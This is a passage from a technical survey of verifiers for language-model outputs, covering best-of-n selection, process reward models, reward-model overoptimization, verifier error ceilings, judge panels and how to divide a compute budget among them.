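Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier on GSM8K to score whole solutions. They labelled each training solution only by whether its final answer was correct, so bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck counted as correct. After every token, the verifier predicts the chance that the solution is right. A version that made a single prediction at the end learned faster at first, but it soon began to overfit and ended up performing worse. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the extra predictions push the verifier to judge the reasoning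 instead of memorising right answers.

A verifier can be much smaller than the model that generates the solutions. In the same experiments, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues say this suggests that the verifier often relies on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. Such a verifier can judge typical attempts well and still give a high score to an unusual attempt that is wrong.

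### Scoring each step

A step-level verifier, usually called a process reward model, scores every step of a solution. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with first showing that this improves mathematical reasoning.

The training data need a label for each step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a rule in which people find the first step that is wrong or that must be revised to reach the right answer. They label all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

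Expert labels are expensive, so *MM-PRM* (2025) describes an automatic alternative. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and each step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after step three but only one of eight after step four, step four probably contains a mistake. Because the labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, a correct step can get a low label if that model rarely solves the rest of the problem.

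Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them. If the estimated chances that four steps are correct are 98%, 95%, 40% and 90%, the solution scores 34%, mostly because of the third step.

Step-level training doesn't guarantee that a verifier works on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that the step-level verifiers of the time typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step.

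### Writing a judgement first

A language model can also write out its reasoning about an attempt before giving a verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) is an early paper on this approach. Writing lets the verifier redo a calculation or work through a doubtful step, but generating the text takes much more computation than reading the attempt once and outputting a number.

### Best-of-n on five attempts

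In the earlier bike-trip problem, Henry rides 25 miles between his two stops. Suppose a model makes five attempts and a verifier gives them these invented scores:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (miles) | 40 | 25 | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

With the first three attempts, best-of-n submits attempt 2, which is right, while a majority vote would submit 40. With all five, best-of-n submits attempt 5, which gives the position of the second stop instead of the distance between the stops. The verifier scored both right attempts above two of the three wrong ones, but it scored attempt 5 highest, which changed the submission from right to wrong.

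### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Both vary between attempts according to a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen attempt | 0 | 2.18 | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| True quality of the chosen attempt | 0 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |

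When quality and error vary equally, half of the winning score is error. In general, the share of the winning score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and treat the effect as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

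In this example, more attempts still improve the result, but by less than they raise the scores. Quality can fall if the verifier greatly overrates a few rare attempts, like the delivery routes that scored well because they skipped a customer. Cobbe and colleagues seem to have found such a case. Their verifier's accuracy improved up to 400 attempts per problem and then declined, which they attribute to the risk of finding incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.

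### Measuring how hard best-of-n selects

Researchers commonly measure the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of outputs that best-of-n submits and the model's ordinary output distribution. This is the average, over submitted outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under best-of-n and its probability under ordinary sampling.

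Let *u* be the share of the model's attempts that score below a given attempt. Any of the *n* attempts could be the winner, and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies that attempt's probability by *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. For the winning attempt, ln *u* is −1/*n* on average. If scores never tie, this gives

$$\text{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

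The distance is 0.8 for 5 attempts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000, whatever the model or the verifier. It grows slowly because best-of-n can only choose among texts the model already writes.

To measure what this selection does to true quality, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, used the small models for best-of-n, and recorded the gold score of each winner. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

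$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the small reward model. This curve rises, peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, it gives:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 43 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, and it still predicted well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, the reward models were barely better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law for the effect of the amount of data, which closely fits their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

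Both studies use another reward model as the ground truth, and that model may itself differ from human judgement. The position of the peak is therefore weak evidence of where a verifier trained on human preferences would start to fail. Cobbe and colleagues also found a decline using real answer keys, so the decline is not just a product of this set-up.

### A limit on the damage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can get worse as *n* grows. Let ε² be the verifier's mean squared error on the model's ordinary attempts, and *p* the chance that an attempt is correct. For a right-or-wrong task, their upper limit on how far best-of-n falls short of always being right is, up to a constant factor,

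$$e^{-np} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term is roughly the chance that no attempt is correct. The second comes from the verifier's errors. Best-of-n can make any attempt at most *n* times as likely, so the mean squared error on the submitted attempts can be up to *n*ε², the square root of which is ε√*n*. If *p* is 10% and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.40 with 10 attempts, 0.08 with 50 and 0.32 with 1,000. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct examples in which the loss does grow with √*n*.

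Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, chooses at random among the attempts that score above a threshold, giving each a chance proportional to how far it exceeds the threshold. A parameter β controls the threshold. For the five bike-trip attempts, a β of 0.1 puts it at about 0.56. Attempt 5 then has a 53% chance of selection, and the two right attempts share the other 47%, up from zero with best-of-n. As the number of attempts grows, β also limits how much more likely any one attempt can become, so a rare wrong attempt with a high score can't dominate the selection.

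Huang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single attempt.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

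With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 attempts was worse than making one attempt, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the two strongest, pessimism made no clear difference. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept *n* at 8,192. Someone who can tune β on problems with known answers could tune *n* in the same way.

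### Combining scores with votes

When different attempts can give the same answer, adding up the scores for each answer also reduces the influence of a single bad score. In the bike-trip example, the answer 25 has a total of 1.35, 45 has 0.82 and 40 has 0.63, so this weighted vote selects 25, which is correct.

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 32 attempts per problem by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its 1.5-billion-parameter verifier was trained to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.

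| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |

Best-of-32 did worse than a plain vote on three of the four benchmarks, but using the same verifier scores in the vote improved it on all four. A verifier can therefore be useful even when its top choice is unreliable.

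A verifier can also learn to use agreement between attempts. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a small network that takes as input the language model's internal representations of all the answers at once. It improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives on mathematics benchmarks. It needs those representations, so it can't score attempts from a model that returns only text.

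### What a written judgement costs

Montgomery and colleagues compared the computation needed for their short scores with that needed for Heimdall, a verifier that writes out its reasoning, on 32 attempts at an AIME 2025 problem.

| Task | Arithmetic operations | Relative to writing the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 attempts | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 100% |
| One short score for each | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |
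| One written judgement of each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 155% |

The written judgements took about 76 times as much compute as the scores. Much of that difference comes from model size rather than from writing out the judgements, because Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the small verifier.

Compute used to judge attempts can't be used to generate more of them. At equal total compute, short scores combined with votes beat written judgements up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 attempts without checking them. Above that, extra attempts added little and written judgements did better.

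The difference in time can be even larger. Kim and colleagues report that their network takes 0.006 seconds to score 16 attempts, while a language model that writes out a comparison takes about 130 seconds. This difference matters most for a system that checks partial results while the attempts are still running.

### Combining weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which combines many reward models and language-model judges. A simple average gives bad verifiers as much influence as good ones, and success rates among the paper's 33 verifiers differed by up to 37.5%. With a large set of labelled answers, weighting the verifiers beat the simple average by up to 11.2 points. Weaver estimates the weights with very few labels, mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

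For example, suppose half of all attempts are correct and three verifiers make independent mistakes. The first and second agree on 74% of attempts, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If verifier *i* is right with probability *q*ᵢ, let *c*ᵢ = 2*q*ᵢ − 1. Two verifiers then agree with probability (1 + *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ)/2, so the three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. It follows that

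$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64$$

so *c*₁ is 0.8 and the first verifier is right 90% of the time. The others come out at 80% and 60%. The best way to combine them is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives the first verifier more influence than the other two together. No step needs the right answer to any individual problem.

The method's weak point is that it assumes verifiers make mistakes independently. Two verifiers that make the same mistakes will often agree, so the method overrates both. Language models with similar training could easily make the same mistakes.

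With Llama 3.3 70B generating the attempts, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. To reduce computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for verification.

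### Finer scores, or evidence

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from a single language model without training it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal, judges that printed whole-number scores gave two runs the same score 27% of the time. LLM-as-a-Verifier instead averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to a score of 14 and 40% to 15, the run gets 14.4. A run with 90% for 14 and 10% for 15 gets 14.1, although an ordinary judge would print 14 for both.

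The method also averages over repeated judgements and separate criteria. To save comparisons, it first compares each run with two others, then compares every run with only the few that did best. With 20 runs and 3 leaders, that takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

Using 20 score levels instead of the coarsest setting modestly improved the verifier's accuracy. It rated a successful run above a failed one 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Kwok and colleagues report scores of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores this high are possible without a very accurate verifier, because on many tasks all the runs succeed and any choice is right.

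In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for checking what a run produced instead of refining a score. In their system, one language model lists the requirements from the task description alone, so a run can't get credit for solving an easier version of the task. Other language models propose tests, run them on the files the agent left, and review the results. Ordinary software then turns the evidence into a verdict, ranging from "refuted" to "verified".

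They tested this on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded runs each. Every run passed on 50 tasks and none passed on 3, which left 36 where the choice of run mattered. Their system got credit on 30 of the 36, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, which used the same model but read only the written record, got credit on 24. The scoring rule probably overstates the new system's performance, because it gives credit if any top-ranked run passes, while a real user has to submit one run. Ties for the top rank are likely with so few possible verdicts.

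Sun, Chen and colleagues also examined the scores that LLM-as-a-Verifier gave to the 180 runs on those 36 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the two best scores for a task was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. When the gap is small, a little noise can change which run is chosen, but this doesn't show that the verifier confuses good runs with bad ones, because the two best runs may both have passed.

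The largest improvement comes from *SWE-World*, by Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), who trained a language model to predict the results of a project's tests without running them. The model writes out its reasoning and a test report, then gives a pass or a fail. With eight attempts per issue, choosing the one with the best average over three predictions raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. But the model's prompt includes the official fix and the benchmark's hidden tests, so it is not a verifier in the sense used here and could not be used this way on a new bug.

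SWE-World still gives a sense of how hard the judgement is. Even when it could compare an attempt with the official fix, the simulator was right only 75% of the time about whether the attempt would pass. In a smaller test, writing out the reasoning first raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

### Can a model judge its own work?

Models can choose among their own attempts better than chance, as Claude did with the edits in CodeMonkeys. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used LLM-as-a-Verifier to score its own runs and chose a passing one on about 28 of the 36 tasks where the choice affected the result. An outside model that read the same runs chose a passing one on 24, but it scored them differently, so the comparison doesn't show that models judge their own runs better than other models do.

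Saad-Falcon and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the known biases of language-model judges. This bias need not harm best-of-n when all the attempts come from one model, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. It could distort a choice between a model's attempt and a person's, and it could make a system stop too early by scoring its own work too highly.

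A model that misreads a problem can repeat the mistake when it judges its answers, just as it can when it writes tests for them. Using a different model as the judge may help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Running a test or inspecting a file adds evidence beyond either model's judgement.

### Choosing the number of attempts

Developers often choose *n* from a curve of best-of-n accuracy against the number of attempts. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 such curves. The median curve came within 1/32 (about 3 percentage points) of its highest value by 10 attempts. Most of the later differences are therefore small enough for measurement error to matter.

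If someone measures accuracy at every budget from 1 to 64 attempts and picks the budget with the highest result, that budget probably looks better than it is. The highest of 64 noisy measurements tends to be one that came out too high by chance, and the top-scoring attempt looks better than it is for the same reason. A separate 95% error bar at each budget doesn't solve this, because the 5% chance of missing the true value is for a budget chosen before seeing the results.

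Sarkar and Baichoo instead calculate a band that contains the whole curve with 95% probability. A developer can then safely rule out any budget whose upper limit is below another budget's lower limit. The band requires many more answers than the curve alone. For 100 questions and up to 64 attempts, 6,400 answers are enough to draw the curve, but a standard method needs 192,000 to guarantee every point to within 1/32 in either direction. Sarkar and Baichoo's method needed 79,133.

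The saving comes from returning to every question in each round. At 64 attempts, differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variation in whether a selected answer is right. This variation doesn't matter when measuring accuracy on a fixed list of questions, but the guarantee then covers only those questions.

Even with this band, picking the budget with the highest lower limit guarantees accuracy only within 1/16, or about 6 points, of the best. The band is precise enough to show a large gain from 1 attempt to 10, but usually not to show whether 40 attempts are better than 10.

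## How a verifier's errors cap success

When a verifier accepts some wrong attempts, extra attempts produce wrong submissions as well as right ones. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the result on a single problem. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the verifier's true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and it is accepted with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

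Suppose a system makes *N* attempts and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. This is equivalent to going through the attempts in random order and submitting the first accepted one. For attempt *j* to be a correct submission, the verifier must reject the *j* − 1 attempts before it, and attempt *j* must be correct and accepted. Adding up these probabilities gives

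$$\text{success}(N) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-s)^{j-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and *a*/*s* is the precision ceiling. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses the same series for agents that retry until a verifier accepts. These agents need 1/*s* attempts on average.

If *p* and *f* are both 5% and the verifier accepts every correct attempt, the formula gives:

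| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99.4% |
| Success | 5% | 33% | 45% | 51% | 51% |

Coverage approaches 100%, but success stops at 51%. The ceiling is easier to understand as odds:

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

A verifier multiplies the model's odds of being right by *t*/*f*. The verifier in the earlier example, with *t* = 100% and *f* = 1%, multiplies them by 100. This caps success at about 50% for a model that is right 1% of the time, and at 99% for a model that is right half the time. Even with unlimited attempts, the weaker model only matches the stronger model's success rate on a single unchecked attempt.

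On a benchmark, the ceiling is the average of *a*/*s* across problems. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measured the effect of verifier errors by reversing a random share of a perfect grader's verdicts on the same 32 attempts at each GSM8K question.

| Verdicts reversed | None | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 77.2% | 53.1% | 28.7% | 21.1% |

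A majority vote on these attempts, which needs no verifier, scored 45.5%. Using a verifier that is wrong 10% of the time is only somewhat better, and using one that is wrong 30% of the time is much worse. If every question had the average success rate of 20.9%, the formula would give 70% for the verifier that is wrong 10% of the time. The real figure is lower because the harder questions have much lower ceilings.

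### Weak tests and weak models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for real test suites. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. The original tests were the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it also passed the extended tests. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model.

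The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This relationship was close to linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command models. For some models, the programs that passed the original tests were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Those models could not match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however many attempts they made.

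Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the incorrect ones. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers, which the original tests missed because they contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. Incorrect programs that passed were also more likely to break style instructions, such as how to name variables.

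The study shows that a weak model can't make up for the errors in these particular tests. It doesn't show that a weak model can never match a strong one, because using the extended tests as the verifier would have removed the errors the study counted. The ceilings of the weakest models are also uncertain. Command Light had no passing program on a substantial share of HumanEval problems after 1,000 attempts per problem, so its precision on those problems is unknown. People wrote the original tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how the results would change with model-written tests, which can also reject correct programs.

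### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result: on HumanEval+, the false positive rate of the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of the earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues, but his rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, while theirs is the share of passing programs that are wrong.

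A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests even when a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 12% of its passing programs are then wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are much harder for the tests to catch, probably because they involve unusual inputs, but it makes far fewer of them.

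For verifiers that give scores, the effect seems to depend on where the threshold is set. Iyengar compared two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter model passed more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter model under 16 of the 19. When he set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had given all of the larger model's answers higher scores, right or wrong. A developer who switches to a stronger model should therefore reset the threshold, which isn't possible with a pass/fail test suite.

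### When a wrong answer costs something

So far, submitting a wrong answer has counted the same as submitting nothing. In practice, a bug that reaches customers can be much worse than an unsolved problem. Let *C* be the cost of an error divided by the benefit of a success. Submitting an answer that has a chance *q* of being right is then worth *q* − *C*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only if

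$$q > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, precision must exceed 50% for a net benefit. If the harm is four times the good, precision must exceed 80%, and if it is eight times, 89%.

On a single problem, precision is the same for every accepted attempt. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* shows that if computation is free, one more attempt after *N* changes the expected reward by

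$$(1-s)^N\left[\,tp - C f(1-p)\right]$$

The sign doesn't depend on *N*, so extra attempts either always raise the expected reward or always lower it. In the paper's example, *p* is 20%, *t* is 90% and *f* is 5%, which gives a precision of 81.8%. If the penalty for an error is five times the reward for a success, the required precision is 83.3%, which is higher than this. More attempts would therefore make a correct submission more likely but lower the expected reward.

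Measured reward can rise and then fall as the number of allowed attempts grows. Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs per HumanEval problem and submitted the first one that passed the original tests within *K* attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *C* points, and submitting nothing scored 0. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the programs. When *C* was 4, the best *K* was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When *C* was large enough, the best *K* was 0.

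These curves can fall as *N* grows, although the success formula never does, because the reward subtracts for wrong submissions while success counts only correct ones. Also, the easy problems on a benchmark mostly get solved first, so when a problem's first passing program comes late, the problem is more likely to be a hard one, where precision is low.

Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. An attempt succeeds 87% of the time on the easy 58% of problems and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This gives the following results:

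| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 56% | 64% | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| Wrong submissions | 11% | 17% | 21% | 25% | 28% |
| Reward per problem, *C* = 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Reward per problem, *C* = 4 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.42 |

More attempts keep producing more correct submissions, but a program that passes on the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third. The best limit is therefore two attempts when *C* is 1 and one attempt when *C* is 4.

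There is similar evidence from mathematics. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts judged 28% of these answers wrong on problems that took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, 35% on problems that took three or four, and 49% on problems that took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found the same trend but only about a quarter to a half as many errors.

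A limit of five attempts is not a general rule, though. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of wrong submissions rose sharply with *K* for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. When errors did little harm, the best *K* was much higher for those models. The researchers couldn't explain the difference, and they didn't estimate how much harm an error does in any real application.

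### When more judges lower precision

Asking several language models to judge each attempt and following the majority reduces errors well if the judges make independent mistakes. But if most of them tend to accept the same wrong answers, the majority will accept those answers more often than a single judge would.

Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the chances that a majority of *k* judges accepts a correct and a wrong attempt. The ceiling depends on the ratio of these, so Iyengar shows that *k* judges lower it exactly when

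$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In one of his examples, 60% of wrong answers are convincing. Any given judge has a 75% chance of accepting each convincing answer and a 5% chance of accepting each of the others. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts 60%, which is all the convincing ones and none of the others. Suppose every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so a panel also accepts 90%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, replacing the single judge with the panel then lowers the ceiling on success from 56% to 50%.

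The ceiling can rise even when a panel accepts more wrong answers than a single judge. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, a very large panel accepts every correct answer, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested this on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, using recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges. He compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts, each obtained the same way.

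| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | up 5% | down 25% |
| Acceptance of correct answers | up 3% | up 7% |
| Average ceiling | about 72% either way | from 57% to 64% |
| Success with 64 attempts | almost unchanged | up 4.8 points |

A third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling hardly changed, and success changed by at most 0.3 points at any number of attempts. Paying for extra judges on MATH-500 was therefore wasteful but not seriously harmful, whereas on GPQA the extra judges were useful.

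Other studies find that panels add less than their size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provides as much information as about 2.2 independent votes, and argues that no weighting of the nine can recover a third independent vote. If all pairs of judges were equally correlated, the formula for repeated attempts at one problem would give a correlation of about 0.39, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes.

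*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels of three or four judges with the best single judge on seven sets of graded answers, and found no panel clearly better on any set. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the panels, because the best judge was chosen after the results were known, while a user would have to choose beforehand.

### Raising the ceiling

The verifier's errors set the ceiling on what repeated sampling can achieve. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* illustrates this with a budget of 12 units, where each attempt uses 1 unit to generate and is right 20% of the time. One selector uses 0.1 units per attempt and finds a correct attempt 65% of the time when there is one. A second uses 0.8 units per attempt and finds it 95% of the time. The budget covers ten attempts with the first selector, which gives 58% success, but only six with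 the second, which gives 70%. The first selector could not reach 70% with any budget, because its success rate is capped at 65%.

A verifier's false acceptances also matter less when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that they reduce success by at most *N* × *f*. If a verifier accepts one wrong attempt in 1,000, its false acceptances lower success by at most 1 percentage point over ten attempts. Even when *p* and *f* are both 5%, three attempts give 13.6% success, compared with 14.3% with a perfect verifier.

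Another way to raise the ceiling is to make the verifier stricter. Most verifiers that give scores let the user choose a threshold, and a higher one usually rejects more correct attempts but even more wrong ones. Here are three invented thresholds for a model that is right 5% of the time:

| Threshold | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Ceiling | Average attempts until acceptance |
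|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 32% | 7 |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | 61% | 20 |
| Strict | 20% | 0.2% | 84% | 84 |

The ROC curve plots *t* against *f* for every threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this curve and the model's success rate determine accuracy on a single problem. As the threshold rises, *t*/*f* approaches the slope of the curve at its strictest end. If that slope is 100, as in the last row, a higher threshold requires more attempts but leaves the ceiling at 84%. If some correct attempts score higher than every wrong one, a high enough threshold raises the ceiling to 100%.

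As *n* grows, best-of-n approaches the same limit. At finite *n*, resampling until an attempt's score exceeds the threshold is at least as accurate for the same average number of attempts, as long as a higher score always means a better chance of being right. But best-of-n can generate all its attempts at once, whereas with resampling each attempt must be scored before the next is generated.

Results with a few attempts are a poor guide to the limit, because they depend on the lenient end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K questions and two larger Qwen3 models score the answers. Accuracy was the same with either verifier when there were few attempts, but differed noticeably when there were more. A developer who chooses a verifier by testing it with a few attempts could easily pick the wrong one for use with many.

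Requiring an attempt to pass several checks also makes a verifier stricter. If each check accepts 10% of wrong attempts and their mistakes are independent, three checks accept only 0.1%. The gain is much smaller when the checks tend to accept the same wrong attempts. Running several checks needn't take much compute, because the system can stop at the first rejection and most wrong attempts fail early. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows that, with this stopping rule, the average number of checks per attempt stays limited however many are required. But correct attempts must also pass every check, and if each check independently rejects 5% of them, only about 60% survive ten checks.

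### Limiting how unusual the answers can be

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, add a limit on how far the submitted outputs may differ from the model's ordinary ones. They call this limit "coverage", which is unrelated to pass@k. The ratio of an output's probability under the selection method to its probability under ordinary sampling, averaged over the submitted outputs, must not exceed a number β. At β = 1, the method has to submit ordinary samples, and a larger β lets it favour some outputs more strongly.

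If a model is right with probability *p*, even a perfect verifier can raise accuracy only to

$$p + \sqrt{p(1-p)(\beta-1)}$$

until it reaches 100% at β = 1/*p*. Mukherjee and colleagues derive how much of this gain an imperfect verifier can achieve. With *p* and *f* both at 5% and *t* at 100%, their formulas give:

| Limit β | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a perfect verifier | 5% | 49% | 70% | 100% |
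| Accuracy with the imperfect verifier | 5% | 35% | 51% | 51% |

At first, loosening the limit helps both verifiers, and the gap between them grows with the square root of β − 1. The imperfect verifier stops improving at about β = 10, which is 1/*s*, at the same 51% ceiling as in the success formula. The perfect verifier continues to improve until β = 20. The gap depends partly on *t* − *f*. A verifier that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often has *t* − *f* = 0 and gives no improvement at any β.

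Submitting the first accepted attempt breaks the limit when β is below 1/*s*. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by sometimes submitting an attempt that the verifier rejected. This lowers accuracy but also reduces the average number of attempts, from about 10 to 7 at β = 5 in the example. Their method requires *s*, which a user would have to estimate. The limit is useful if unusual outputs carry risks that the verifier doesn't check for. Someone who cares only about correctness has no reason to impose it.

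### Choosing how to spend a budget

More attempts, a stronger model, extra judges and a stricter threshold all draw on the same budget. Iyengar proposes a method called SPLIT for choosing among them. A developer first collects a small set of problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts at each. SPLIT uses this data to estimate how difficulty varies, how often the verifier makes each kind of error, and how often different models fail on the same problems. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of each combination that fits the budget, and picks the best.

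Models and judges make overlapping mistakes. On MATH, for example, the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B have a correlation of 0.80. If their failures were independent, dividing the attempts between them would have added about 5 points of coverage, but it added 1.6.

Iyengar tested SPLIT on problems it had not seen and compared its choice with the best one in hindsight. With the language-model judges, and a judge call priced the same as an attempt, the average losses were:

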